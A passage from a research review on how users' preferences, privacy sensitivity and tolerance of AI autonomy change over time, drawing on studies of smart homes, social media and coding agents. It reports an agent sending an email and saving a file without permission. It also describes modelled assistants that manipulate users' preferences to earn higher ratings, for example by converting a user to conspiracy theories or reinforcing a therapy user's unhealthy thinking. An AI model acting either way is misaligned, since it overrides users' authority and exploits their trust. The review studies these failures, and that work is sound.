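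In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, on examples to make such inferences. It predicted what simulated agents would do next from observations of them moving around small grids. They distinguish what the network learned about agents in general from what it inferred about one agent from observations of that agent, which correspond to the beliefs before and after the evidence in Bayes' rule. In a simple test with agents that moved at random but had individual habits, the network's predictions came close to the best possible Bayesian ones.

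In one test of ToMnet, some agents were heavily penalised for moving and generally took the nearest object. When an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again. Its prediction was less confident when the agent had taken the nearest one. By the same logic, a user who comes down two flights of stairs to lock the door gives the assistant stronger evidence of her preference than one who locks it as she passes.

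In ToMnet's experiments on goals, however, each agent had fixed preferences, and the network summed its summaries of past episodes without regard to their order. Like the plain average, it therefore could not distinguish an agent's old habits from its new ones. It also predicted best for the kind of agent it had trained on, which suggests that an assistant trained only on users who never change would initially expect every user to stay the same.

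An assistant can update its theory of mind with a calculation as simple as the one for tolerant and wary users, in which the hidden preference is the user's type. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise present their network as a way to make inferences and predictions.

### When the assistant causes the change

All the methods so far assume the user's preferences change independently of the assistant. But a user may grow used to unlocked doors because the assistant keeps unlocking them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to maximise reward under one fixed scoring rule. In their extension, the rule depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

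Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The same could happen with the front door. If the first ten unlockings each do harm of 4 and she then gets used to them and values each later one at 1, the later benefits offset the initial harm by the fiftieth delivery. In the record, she would appear to have become tolerant, and the assistant would appear to have tracked the change accurately.

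Freezing the user model doesn't remove the problem, because an assistant that serves only the user's initial preferences has an incentive to keep her as she was or change her back. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, likes to hear while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages that thinking. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. Serving initial preferences can even produce a change that the user comes to regret. Another character, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that pursues his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable.

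Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can hold her to old wishes |
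| Natural shifts | The user's as she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, if the assistant leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step ahead | Can still favour harmful influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
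| Privileged reward | That of one version of her, which the designer considers correct | The designer must decide which version that is |
| Unambiguous improvement | That of every version she could become | May permit nothing at all |

Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule does not in itself give an assistant an incentive to influence the user. That incentive arises when the assistant chooses actions for their effect on later approval. A designer can weaken it by having the assistant look only one delivery ahead. But in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gives the best immediate result and damages the user's trust later, so a shortsighted system chooses it and a longer-sighted one does not. Changing how far ahead the assistant plans therefore removes some kinds of harmful influence and can introduce others.

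An assistant may also influence its user without planning to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a user whose circumstances keep changing and who gradually adapts her values to them. Her assistant estimates her values with a forgetting average that by default keeps 90 per cent at each step. This estimate is always somewhat out of date, and the assistant's conversation and advice pull her values towards it.

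When circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, their equation for a single user puts her a distance of (*v/w*)(1 + *α/λ*) behind. Here *w* is how quickly she adapts by herself, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is the share of new evidence in the assistant's estimate. At the default values (*w* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant learned five times as fast (*λ* = 0.5), she would be 24 steps behind.

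She may not notice the pull, because the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is *v/λ*, however strong the pull is. A stronger pull makes her lag further behind her circumstances, but the assistant seems to fit her as well as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They simulated a thousand users after a sudden change and found that recovery took much longer when a strong pull was combined with slow learning, and that users kept using the assistant while they were badly adapted.

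The model from Tomašev and colleagues supports continual updating, but only under its own assumptions. They build AI's influence on people into the equations and define adapting to circumstances as an improvement. They acknowledge that some changes in society are harmful and that holding on to older values could then protect people. They also warn that very fast updating may cause oscillations. As evidence that AI influences people, they cite experiments in which it shifted views on policy and weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Those experiments did not measure how much people want an assistant to do unasked, so the size of AI's influence on that preference, or on privacy sensitivity, remains unknown.

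Faster updating cannot answer Carroll and colleagues' objection either. If the assistant has made the user tolerant, updating faster only lets it detect the change sooner. To identify its own influence, the assistant would have to know how her preferences would have developed without it, which nobody can observe for one person. A trial that gave assistants to some households and not others could estimate the average effect.

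### Reasoning with the user

The most cautious objective in the table permits an action only if it would leave every version of the user at least as well off as she would be without the assistant. At the front door, her tolerant self wants parcels indoors and her wary self wants the door locked, so the assistant leaves the parcels outside. This protects her from unwanted influence but makes the assistant useless for this task and recreates the one-sided evidence problem.

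In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the Oxford philosopher Lang (2025) discusses assistants that help people live by their own values. Such an assistant can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept every revision. When a user rejects the assistant's picture of her, the picture may have been wrong from the start, her values may have changed, or she may be making excuses for failing to live up to them. Lang proposes that the assistant and the user work out together what has changed.

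Lang's assistant asks what she used to believe and why she now thinks otherwise, and explains its own doubts. Saying she has "never" held a value suggests an error in the user model, while "no longer" suggests a real change. An abrupt, important and unexplained change needs more explanation than a small one. If it's still unclear what happened, the assistant should wait for more evidence before revising anything.

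In the front door case, the distinction between "never" and "no longer" is useful, and the assistant can draw it by asking one short question. Demanding reasons is less suitable, because a frightened user shouldn't have to justify locking her own door, and waiting for better evidence would leave it unlocked. The assistant could lock the door at once and ask about the cause later, but require a clear answer before it starts unlocking the door again.

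Asking for reasons makes more sense when someone has tried to bind her future self. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and then asks it to order some. Obeying immediately would defeat the purpose of her instruction, but always refusing would ignore the possibility that she has changed her mind. The assistant can respect both requests by asking her what has changed, although someone has to decide what it should do if she insists without giving a reason.

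Lang recognises that conversation itself influences the user. A user who thinks the assistant knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. Lang replies that people can choose how strongly their assistant may influence them, that a cautious setting can be the default, and that advertisers, friends and family already influence them. Influence is ordinary, but an assistant that has years of private records and controls the front door is unusually well placed to exert it. The assistant could also affect which setting the user prefers.

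Lang supports his proposal with philosophical argument and presents no trial with users. Some precautions nevertheless take little effort. The assistant can ask "Should couriers come in, or should I keep the door locked?", which is less leading than "Are you more relaxed about couriers now?" It can also store each answer with what it had recently done or suggested, so that a later review can check whether her tolerance rose after repeated prompting.

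## Repeated surveys: how everyday and privacy preferences change

The calculations so far use an assumed rate of preference change. Measuring the real rate requires asking the same people the same questions more than once. Psychologists have done this for broad personality traits, over years. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed everyday preferences over 13 weeks. They were building a test of language models and wanted its simulated users' preferences to change about as often as real people's do.

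### Seven surveys in thirteen weeks

The 160 participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences, on matters such as spicy food, crowds and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

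Li and colleagues count an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were underway, 17.5 per cent met this standard (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). This percentage depends heavily on how large a move is required.

| Minimum move | Share of events that qualify | Average number of ratings moved | Average size of those moves |
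|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

Three points is a large change on this scale, since a person who starts at the neutral 4 can move that far only by going to one end. Someone who goes from mildly liking crowds (5) to mildly disliking them (3) isn't counted, although an assistant that books her restaurants should now choose differently. The count also leaves out events that moved only one rating or all six, because the simulated users change two to five preferences at a time. It ignores direction, so one rating may have risen while another fell.

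In other ways the figure probably overstates how often preferences change. Participants picked the six preferences they thought the event might affect, and these are likely to move more than preferences in general. People also answer the same question differently when nothing has happened, because they are tired or interpret it differently. A comparison with fortnights in which the planned event did not take place would show how much of the 17.5 per cent comes from this. The dataset allows the comparison, since some events were delayed or cancelled and everyone kept rating the 52 fixed preferences. But Li and colleagues exclude those events from their estimate, and their appendix does not report how stable preferences were without an event.

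Ordinary inconsistency could produce a rate of this size. If each rating independently had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points by accident, about 18 per cent of events would qualify even if nobody's preferences had changed. But those qualifying events would have an average of 2.2 moved ratings each, and the observed average is 2.61, so something seems to have moved several ratings together. It may have been the event, though a bad mood on the day of the survey would have the same effect.

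A change also must last to count as preference drift, but the estimate uses only two ratings, taken two weeks apart. Participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, so other researchers can use the released data to check which changes lasted.

In the first survey, participants also predicted how they would rate each preference in every later survey, up to twelve weeks ahead, and they updated these forecasts as the study went on. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the forecasts were, but they point out that the data could be used to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If participants had this bias, their forecasts would show less change than their later ratings did. People with this bias would also say "yes" too often if an assistant asked them, "Will you still want this in six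 months?"

None of the 13 categories of preference covers privacy or how much to delegate to an assistant. The two closest are probably risk and novelty, and planning and structure. Participants said only once, in a final survey, whether they would find an AI that tracks preferences useful and acceptable, so the study can't show whether those views changed. The sample is also unusual. Of the participants whose age group is reported, all but one were under 40, split about evenly between those under 30 and those in their thirties. 80 per cent of the sample were single, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. The 17.5 per cent figure therefore can't be used as a rate of change for autonomy tolerance or privacy sensitivity.

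### Six households and their devices

*It did not give me an option to decline* (2021) follows the privacy choices of 22 people in six British households during a six-month study. They chose smart speakers, cameras and other devices, received them free and used them at home. Chalhoub (2022), in *The UX of Things*, gives a longer account based on 47 interviews, 47 sets of field notes and 13 diaries that another project had collected. The households' timelines show how a person's choices can change for different reasons.

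In one household, the parents put an Amazon Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, in the bathroom in week 9 and discovered the same week that it had a camera. According to the timeline, they felt uncomfortable about it in week 18 and covered the camera in week 22. This disabled the motion sensor that woke the screen, and by week 26 they had accepted the loss. They may never have wanted a camera in the bathroom, but their knowledge of the device changed, and they acted on it 13 weeks after the discovery. If the study had ended in week 12, it would have missed both their discomfort and their decision to cover the camera.

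New knowledge can also make people more tolerant. Adam, in another household, was at first "scared" of his Google Home speakers, but came to feel comfortable because he could stop them listening with a physical button. His comfort depended on that button, so an assistant that inferred from his settings that he no longer cared about privacy might wrongly assume he would accept a device without one.

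In week 2, Carrie, in a third household, refused several permissions that her Google Home requested. By week 10 she was missing features, and she could not stream music unless she let Google track her web and app activity. She gave minimal consent in week 11 and fuller consent by week 15, and eventually she automatically agreed to tracking whenever she set up a Google device. "You have to be willing for some kind of data to be collected," she told the researchers. A user model built from her settings would show falling privacy sensitivity, but she may only have become resigned to tracking. An assistant could check by asking whether she would allow tracking if she could stream music without it.

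In a fourth household, the circumstances changed. The parents installed a security camera in week 1 to protect the home, were watching its footage for entertainment by week 3, and were using it to monitor their children by week 6. By week 15, their teenage daughter found it intrusive. She could not delete footage of herself because her parents would not give her the password. Her wish for privacy may have stayed constant while the use of the camera changed. A permission that covers "the camera" without stating its purpose will not account for this kind of change.

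Chalhoub concludes that consent needs are dynamic because people withhold, grant, revoke and amend permission at different times. These changes occurred in the households studied, but six households are too few to establish how often they happen. The project also sought dual-income families who favoured new technology, and the Covid-19 lockdown began during the fieldwork. Consent was much easier to give than to withhold. Ten participants agreed to share some personal data with little effort, and one couple never returned to the choices they had made during set-up, so their unchanged settings are weak evidence that they were still content.

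### When objecting is risky

Resignation is harder to detect when the person affected depends on the device's owner. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied smart homes in Jordan before and after the country's 2023 data protection law. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. The interviewees included householders, their domestic workers, policymakers and activists.

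Awareness of privacy rose after the law, but so did acceptance of monitoring. It is unclear how the law applies inside private homes, and householders who had justified cameras as a security measure now argued that they were legal. Many domestic workers in Jordan are migrants who cannot change employer without written approval. Albayaydh and colleagues found that workers adapted to closer monitoring and resisted it only in limited ways because they needed the job.

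The interviews did not measure the size of the change, and 12 of the people interviewed in 2025 were new. Still, they show how a household's records could mislead an assistant. The account owner has become more confident in using the camera, while the employee it records has stopped objecting. If the assistant treats her silence as approval, it will miss that she stays silent because she depends on her employer.

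### Old posts and their audiences

Social media offers longer records, because a post keeps its audience setting until someone changes it. In *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media*, Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues (2019) showed each of 78 Facebook users five of their own posts, chosen at random, and asked whether the setting was still right. The posts had a median age of 2.6 years. Participants wanted to change the setting on 25.5 per cent of the posts, and 65 per cent of participants wanted to change at least one.

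Participants wanted a smaller audience for 54 posts, including 37 they would delete, and a larger one for 45. Assuming that people always become more private with age would therefore have been wrong for nearly half of these posts. Participants rated 34 of the 99 changes as moderately or extremely important and the rest as slightly important or not important at all.

This was a single re-evaluation, so it doesn't show what people wanted when they posted. A mismatch found years later may be an original mistake that nobody had corrected. Mondal and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of 200 Facebook users by Liu and colleagues, in which 63 per cent of posts reached a larger audience than their owners wanted. Facebook has also changed its default audience several times.

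The audience for a post can change while its privacy setting stays the same. Among participants with accounts at least ten years old, the median user had more than four times as many friends in 2018 as in 2009, so "friends only" had come to include far more people. Users were still about as willing to share a post with friends they had added since writing it as with those who were already friends at the time.

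Life events probably account for some of the real changes of mind. Just over half of the participants said that such events had affected what they shared, most often a change in a relationship or the birth of a child. One wanted to restrict a post about a trip with a former partner because they were now engaged to someone else. But earlier studies that Mondal and colleagues review found only weak correlations between life events and the audience people wanted for old posts. One of those studies also asked users to predict how visible they would want a post to be in future, and their predictions were often wrong. This is direct evidence that people mispredict their privacy preferences, and Li and colleagues' data could reveal the same kind of error for everyday tastes.

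Repeated surveys from the same period found a clearer trend. *A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior* (2011) reports online surveys conducted between April 2009 and March 2011. Respondents' privacy concerns and their distrust of social media sites rose significantly over that time. They disclosed less about themselves and became less willing to connect with new people online. Follow-up interviews suggested that they were improvising ways to reduce risks, which suggests they had learned about a threat at least as much as they had come to value privacy more. Their circumstances were also changing, since Facebook made posts public by default in 2010.

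People interviewed for *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) described a similar move towards privacy over longer periods. One had lost interest in social media more than ten years earlier and had become much more private since. People may adjust such memories to fit how they see themselves now. Interviewees also struggled to apply their new preferences to things they had shared years before. An assistant that searches a user's old posts and messages would find many things the user might no longer share.

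Answers also differ between settings at the same point in time. *Click here for confusion*, ISI's report on a 2025 study of six platforms, notes that participants were often comfortable with others seeing their profile or connections on LinkedIn because of its professional focus. LinkedIn's default settings exposed users just as much as those of the other platforms. An assistant that learned a user's privacy preferences from LinkedIn in January and from Facebook in June could mistake this difference for drift.

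### How often to check again

These studies give a designer at best a rough range for the rate of change. In the 13-week dataset, about 8 per cent of all ratings linked to events were large moves in qualifying events. If a user had a new experience every two weeks, and each could affect the same preference, that preference would change about twice a year. This estimate is high because it counts moods and careless answers as changes. The Facebook posts suggest a lower rate. If settings go out of date at a steady rate, 25.5 per cent after 2.6 years means about 11 per cent a year, or one change in nine years.

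The earlier illustration used values of 0.1 for the burden of a question and 1 for each mistake. With those values and one delivery a day, the assistant would ask once every six deliveries at the higher rate of change and roughly once every 25 at the lower one, according to the formula for changes at random times. The interval varies less than the rate, so this rough range of rates is still somewhat useful. However, no study covered here has measured the rate for door locks, and it may lie outside the range.

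The time between surveys limits which changes they can detect. Ratings taken two weeks apart reflect passing moods as well as lasting changes, and researchers need at least a third rating to see whether a shift persists. With two surveys several years apart, researchers are less likely to mistake one bad week for a trend, but they can't detect changes that reversed in between or tell when the remaining ones happened. A designer could combine short and long intervals by surveying a few users every two weeks for a year and using their answers to set the schedule for everyone else.

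An assistant can also concentrate its regular questions where settings are most likely to need changing. Mondal and colleagues trained a program to flag posts whose settings probably needed attention. On a standard measure of accuracy, it scored about four times as high as a simple rule based on how much friends interacted, and many of its most useful inputs could be collected without asking the user anything. A home assistant could similarly ask sooner when someone moves in, when a camera is put to a new use, or when an update adds a microphone. It should also ask again some weeks later, since the couple with the camera in their bathroom took three months to cover it.

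## Usage records and trials: how much autonomy people give agents over time

An agent that asks for permission creates a record of how often its user agrees and when she tells it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses such records for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. These records are direct evidence of autonomy tolerance, which the repeated surveys of everyday preferences did not measure.

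### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but they could switch on full automatic approval instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for those who had reached 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.

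Both figures can rise together because interrupting the agent replaces approving its steps. A user who approves every step can reject an edit to the wrong file before it happens. Once she has approved everything in advance, she has to watch the work and stop the agent herself. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving individual actions to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. Even so, they interrupt only about 9 per cent of turns.

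An interruption is poor evidence that a user wants the agent to do less. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 5 per cent, users changed the requirements.

An agent can still ask questions when its actions are approved automatically. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user can be tired of permission prompts and still want the agent to ask about such choices.

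### Other explanations for the rise

The increase in automatic approval may reflect preference drift, but it could also occur without anyone changing their mind, because people who like autonomous agents are more likely to keep using one. Suppose 100 people try Claude Code, and 20 of them always approve automatically while 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, the share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic's curve compares users by how many sessions they have completed, and the company doesn't report how much individual users changed.

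The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The study, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Others may have wanted more autonomy from the start but taken time to find the setting. They appear cautious in the usage records until they change the default, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain part of the rise.

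Later records suggest that habit and fatigue matter as well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic infers that many people approve prompts reflexively, though it published the figures to support a new default with fewer prompts. The high approval rate could also reflect good judgement, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But someone who switches the prompts off after hundreds of them may just be tired of being asked. That fatigue raises *a* in the front-door calculation and leaves *p* unchanged.

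By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without a permission prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Each rule lasts until the user removes it, so the share can grow as rules accumulate, even if nobody becomes more tolerant of agent autonomy. The rule is also a small example of one-time personalisation, because it still applies after the user has forgotten writing it.

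Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have by default used an automated check of each action instead of asking the user to approve it. A session without approval prompts is therefore weaker evidence of what the user wants than it was before. Switching back to manual approval is stronger evidence, because the user has to change the default.

Part of the increase may also come from a better product. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, users can step in less without lowering their standards. However, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, with no jumps when new models were released. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better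 models were not the only cause, but frequent software updates could produce equally smooth growth. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

People were also using the agent for different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20 per cent. A user might always let an agent draft reports unsupervised but check every repair to a live website. If she now uses it more for writing and less for repairs, the average autonomy she gives it rises, even though she allows it the same autonomy on each kind of task as before.

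The same report finds that one instruction from a novice leads to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Claude rated expertise by how well the person understood the task, so an experienced programmer could count as a novice in an unfamiliar language. Experts may get more work from each instruction because their instructions are clearer. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it cannot show how individuals changed.

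Even if programmers do give agents more autonomy over time, people might not do the same at home. Code is easy to test, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. On Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. An experienced programmer can approve fewer actions because she can watch the agent and step in. Someone upstairs can't do that when her assistant unlocks the front door for a courier, because he may already be in the hall by the time she hears the lock turn.

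### Comfort grows as an agent becomes predictable

Measuring the same people more than once avoids the problem of users who leave. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DoubleAgents* with ten daily AI users from their university community, on two consecutive days. Each participant had an agent schedule four seminar speakers, played by language models. The agent proposed plans and emails for the participant to approve or edit, and turned the edits into written policies and templates that it kept for the second day. If a speaker's reply fell outside the policies, such as a request to present by Zoom, the agent stopped and asked the participant what to do.

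Participants' rating of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.02). Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and their comfort with letting it both draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send emails unchecked didn't change significantly when the emails asked a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that these emails usually fell outside the plan.

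The agent was also changing as it learned how participants wrote and what they wanted, and some reported having to edit less on the second day. They may have kept the same standards and correctly judged that the agent now came closer to meeting them. A comparison group whose agent lost its policies overnight would help separate growing tolerance from better personalisation. Two days is also too short to show a lasting change.

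Long and colleagues also had two doctoral students use the agent to organise three real events over periods of 4 to 12 days. Both found it useful, but they approved every action, so these deployments don't show what they would have let it send without their approval.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how an AI's successes and failures change delegation when the AI itself stays the same. In the study, 240 American adults completed ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In every round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw whether the AI had been right. They also estimated how likely it was to be right next time. The AI's accuracy was fixed in advance at 30 per cent for grammar, 60 per cent for trips and 90 per cent for pictures.

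Participants raised their estimates after successes and lowered them after failures, but on average they moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the version of the rule that Biswas and colleagues used, the first update is the gap between the result and the current belief, divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of past results that the person's initial belief is worth. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and *n* is 9. A failure should lower her estimate by 8 percentage points and a success should raise it by 2. If she moves half as far, the changes are 4 points and 1 point. A single failure can therefore undo about four successes without any overreaction, because she expected success and learns more from a failure.

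These estimates predicted delegation. Participants whose estimate of the AI was ten points higher had about a fifth higher odds of delegating, and those who were ten points more confident in their own ability had about a seventh lower odds, in each case with the other measure held constant. Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher. A user who is pleased with an assistant's shopping lists may likewise trust it too much with a door lock.

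Experience can therefore change how much people delegate even if they still want the same results. However, Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy, and a user who believes an agent would write a good email can still object to the agent sending one.

### Good work without permission

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of 20 computer science undergraduates, distinguishes the quality of an agent's work from its permission to act. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one session of about 45 minutes, they gave it five tasks involving mock documents and a test email account, and rated each task on five-point scales.

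| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", where users accept the work as competent but regret that the agent acted without their authorisation. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused first. His objection fits the fixed penalty *k* for unasked actions in the front-door calculation.

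Errors may have played a part, since the email also received the lowest rating for success. The questionnaire also asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites worries about what could have gone wrong. But the agent acting without permission explains their comments better than poor work does. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without mentioning it, although the schedule was useful.

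High stakes alone didn't produce the same demand for approval. A mistake in the submission check could have led a student to hand in the wrong assignment, yet this task had the lowest demand. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could check, whereas the email reached another person and could not be recalled. An unlocked door resembles the email in both respects. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the submission check and the email task differed in several ways, so they can't say which difference mattered most.

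The study doesn't show that the overstep reduced trust for long. The average trust rating was at least 3.80 for every other task, and each student sent only one email. Repeating the email task a week later, with and without a preview, would show whether the first experience had made the students more cautious.

People's views before they use an agent can also differ from their reactions afterwards. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated how much of a task an AI should do, from none (0) to all (4), for nine everyday tasks from a set of 45. The average ratings were 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.09 for household management and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

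In a quarter of the answers about communication, respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task. People can want an agent to do all the work and still want a final check, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the students' reaction. One respondent wanted an assistant to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of it, by 0.16 points after adjustment for trust and other factors. This matches the direction in the coding records, but Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people only once. Using AI may have made people more willing to delegate, or people who were already willing may have tried it sooner.

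Privacy concern had no independent association with how much automation people wanted, but it may still affect delegation. If worries about privacy lower trust in an agent, controlling for trust can hide part of their effect. The questions were also about data sharing and inferences from personal data, so the answers provide little evidence about how people feel about letting strangers into a hallway.

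### Which way tolerance drifts

On average, autonomy tolerance rises with experience in both the coding records and the two-day trial, but neither shows how much of the rise is preference drift. The student study suggests that a single overstep by the agent can lower tolerance, at least for the action concerned. Whether tolerance rises or falls probably depends on the kind of action. People become more willing to let an agent do routine work that they can check, but many still want to decide on the plan or approve a message before the agent sends it to someone else.

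If a user's tolerance for autonomy rises, an assistant with a frozen user model keeps asking questions the user no longer wants, and if it falls, the assistant keeps acting when it should ask. The losses from these two errors are very unequal with the original front-door values.

| Probability in the frozen model | True probability | What the assistant does | Better choice | Loss per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
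| 0.6 | 0.97 | Asks, worth 0.77 | Act, worth 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | Acts, worth −1.0 | Ask, worth 0.4 | 1.4 |

Even if she is now so tired of questions that each one is a loss of 0.6 for her, the loss in the first case is only 0.48. Simulations of a user whose tolerance falls therefore cover the more harmful kind of drift, although the coding records suggest that the average user's tolerance rises.

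An assistant should need stronger evidence to start acting without asking than to go back to asking. If users approve nearly every prompt out of habit, another approval is weak evidence that they want it to stop asking. An instruction such as "Stop asking me about parcels" is much stronger evidence, and the assistant can apply it only to parcels.

The assistant should also limit how far it generalises from an objection. The students objected strongly to the unreviewed email but were still content to let the agent search files and compare offers without asking. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy carry over between tasks, but only about three points in ten. After a complaint about an email, the assistant should therefore ask before sending the next one but continue to search files without asking.

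## A simulated smart home: fixed and updated user models compared

*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) compares a user model fitted once with one that the assistant keeps revising, in a simulated household where autonomy tolerance falls, the more harmful direction in the front-door example. Xu, Wan and Xue presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as a benchmark, a standard test that other researchers can run on their own assistants. Because they set the simulated user's preferences themselves, they know exactly when these changed and by how much, which surveys and usage records can't establish.

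### One hour in the simulated home

Each step of the simulation represents one hour. The program updates the time of day and the indoor temperature, and determines whether anyone is at home, whether a sensor has detected movement and whether a delivery is waiting. It then checks which of a few household routines apply. These can propose switching on a light when there is movement, cooling a hot room, or unlocking the door for a delivery. If several routines apply, the program picks one at random, so the assistant gets at most one proposal an hour.

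The assistant can execute the action, delay it, do nothing, or ask the user and act only if she approves. If it delays or does nothing, the same situation may come up again later. If an action fails because the device is offline or malfunctions, the program retries it a limited number of times.

The simulation runs for hundreds of hours without a reset. Most tests of AI agents reset after each task, so they can't show how an assistant handles a user whose preferences change partway through.

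### How the simulated user decides

The user has an autonomy tolerance, *α*, and a privacy sensitivity, *π*, both between 0 and 1, and most of the assistants can't see either. For each proposal, the program calculates the probability that she approves:

*d* = *b*₀ + *w*α·*α* + *b*ₖ − *w*π·*π*·*I*

Here *b*₀ is the starting level for every proposal, and *b*ₖ raises or lowers it for the type of action. The weights *w*α and *w*π determine how much her two attitudes matter. *I* is 1 for a privacy-sensitive action such as unlocking the door and 0 otherwise, so her privacy sensitivity has no effect on whether she wants a light on. The program treats results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1, then draws her answer at random with that probability.

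Xu and colleagues don't publish the weights, so this example uses invented values: *b*₀ = 0.2, *w*α = 0.7, *w*π = 0.6 and *b*ₖ = 0. A user with tolerance *α* = 0.9 and privacy sensitivity *π* = 0.2 approves of a light with probability 0.83 and of an unlocked door with probability 0.71. In the strong version of preference drift, tolerance abruptly falls and privacy sensitivity abruptly rises. If *α* becomes 0.2 and *π* becomes 0.9, she approves of the light with probability 0.34 and never approves of the door.

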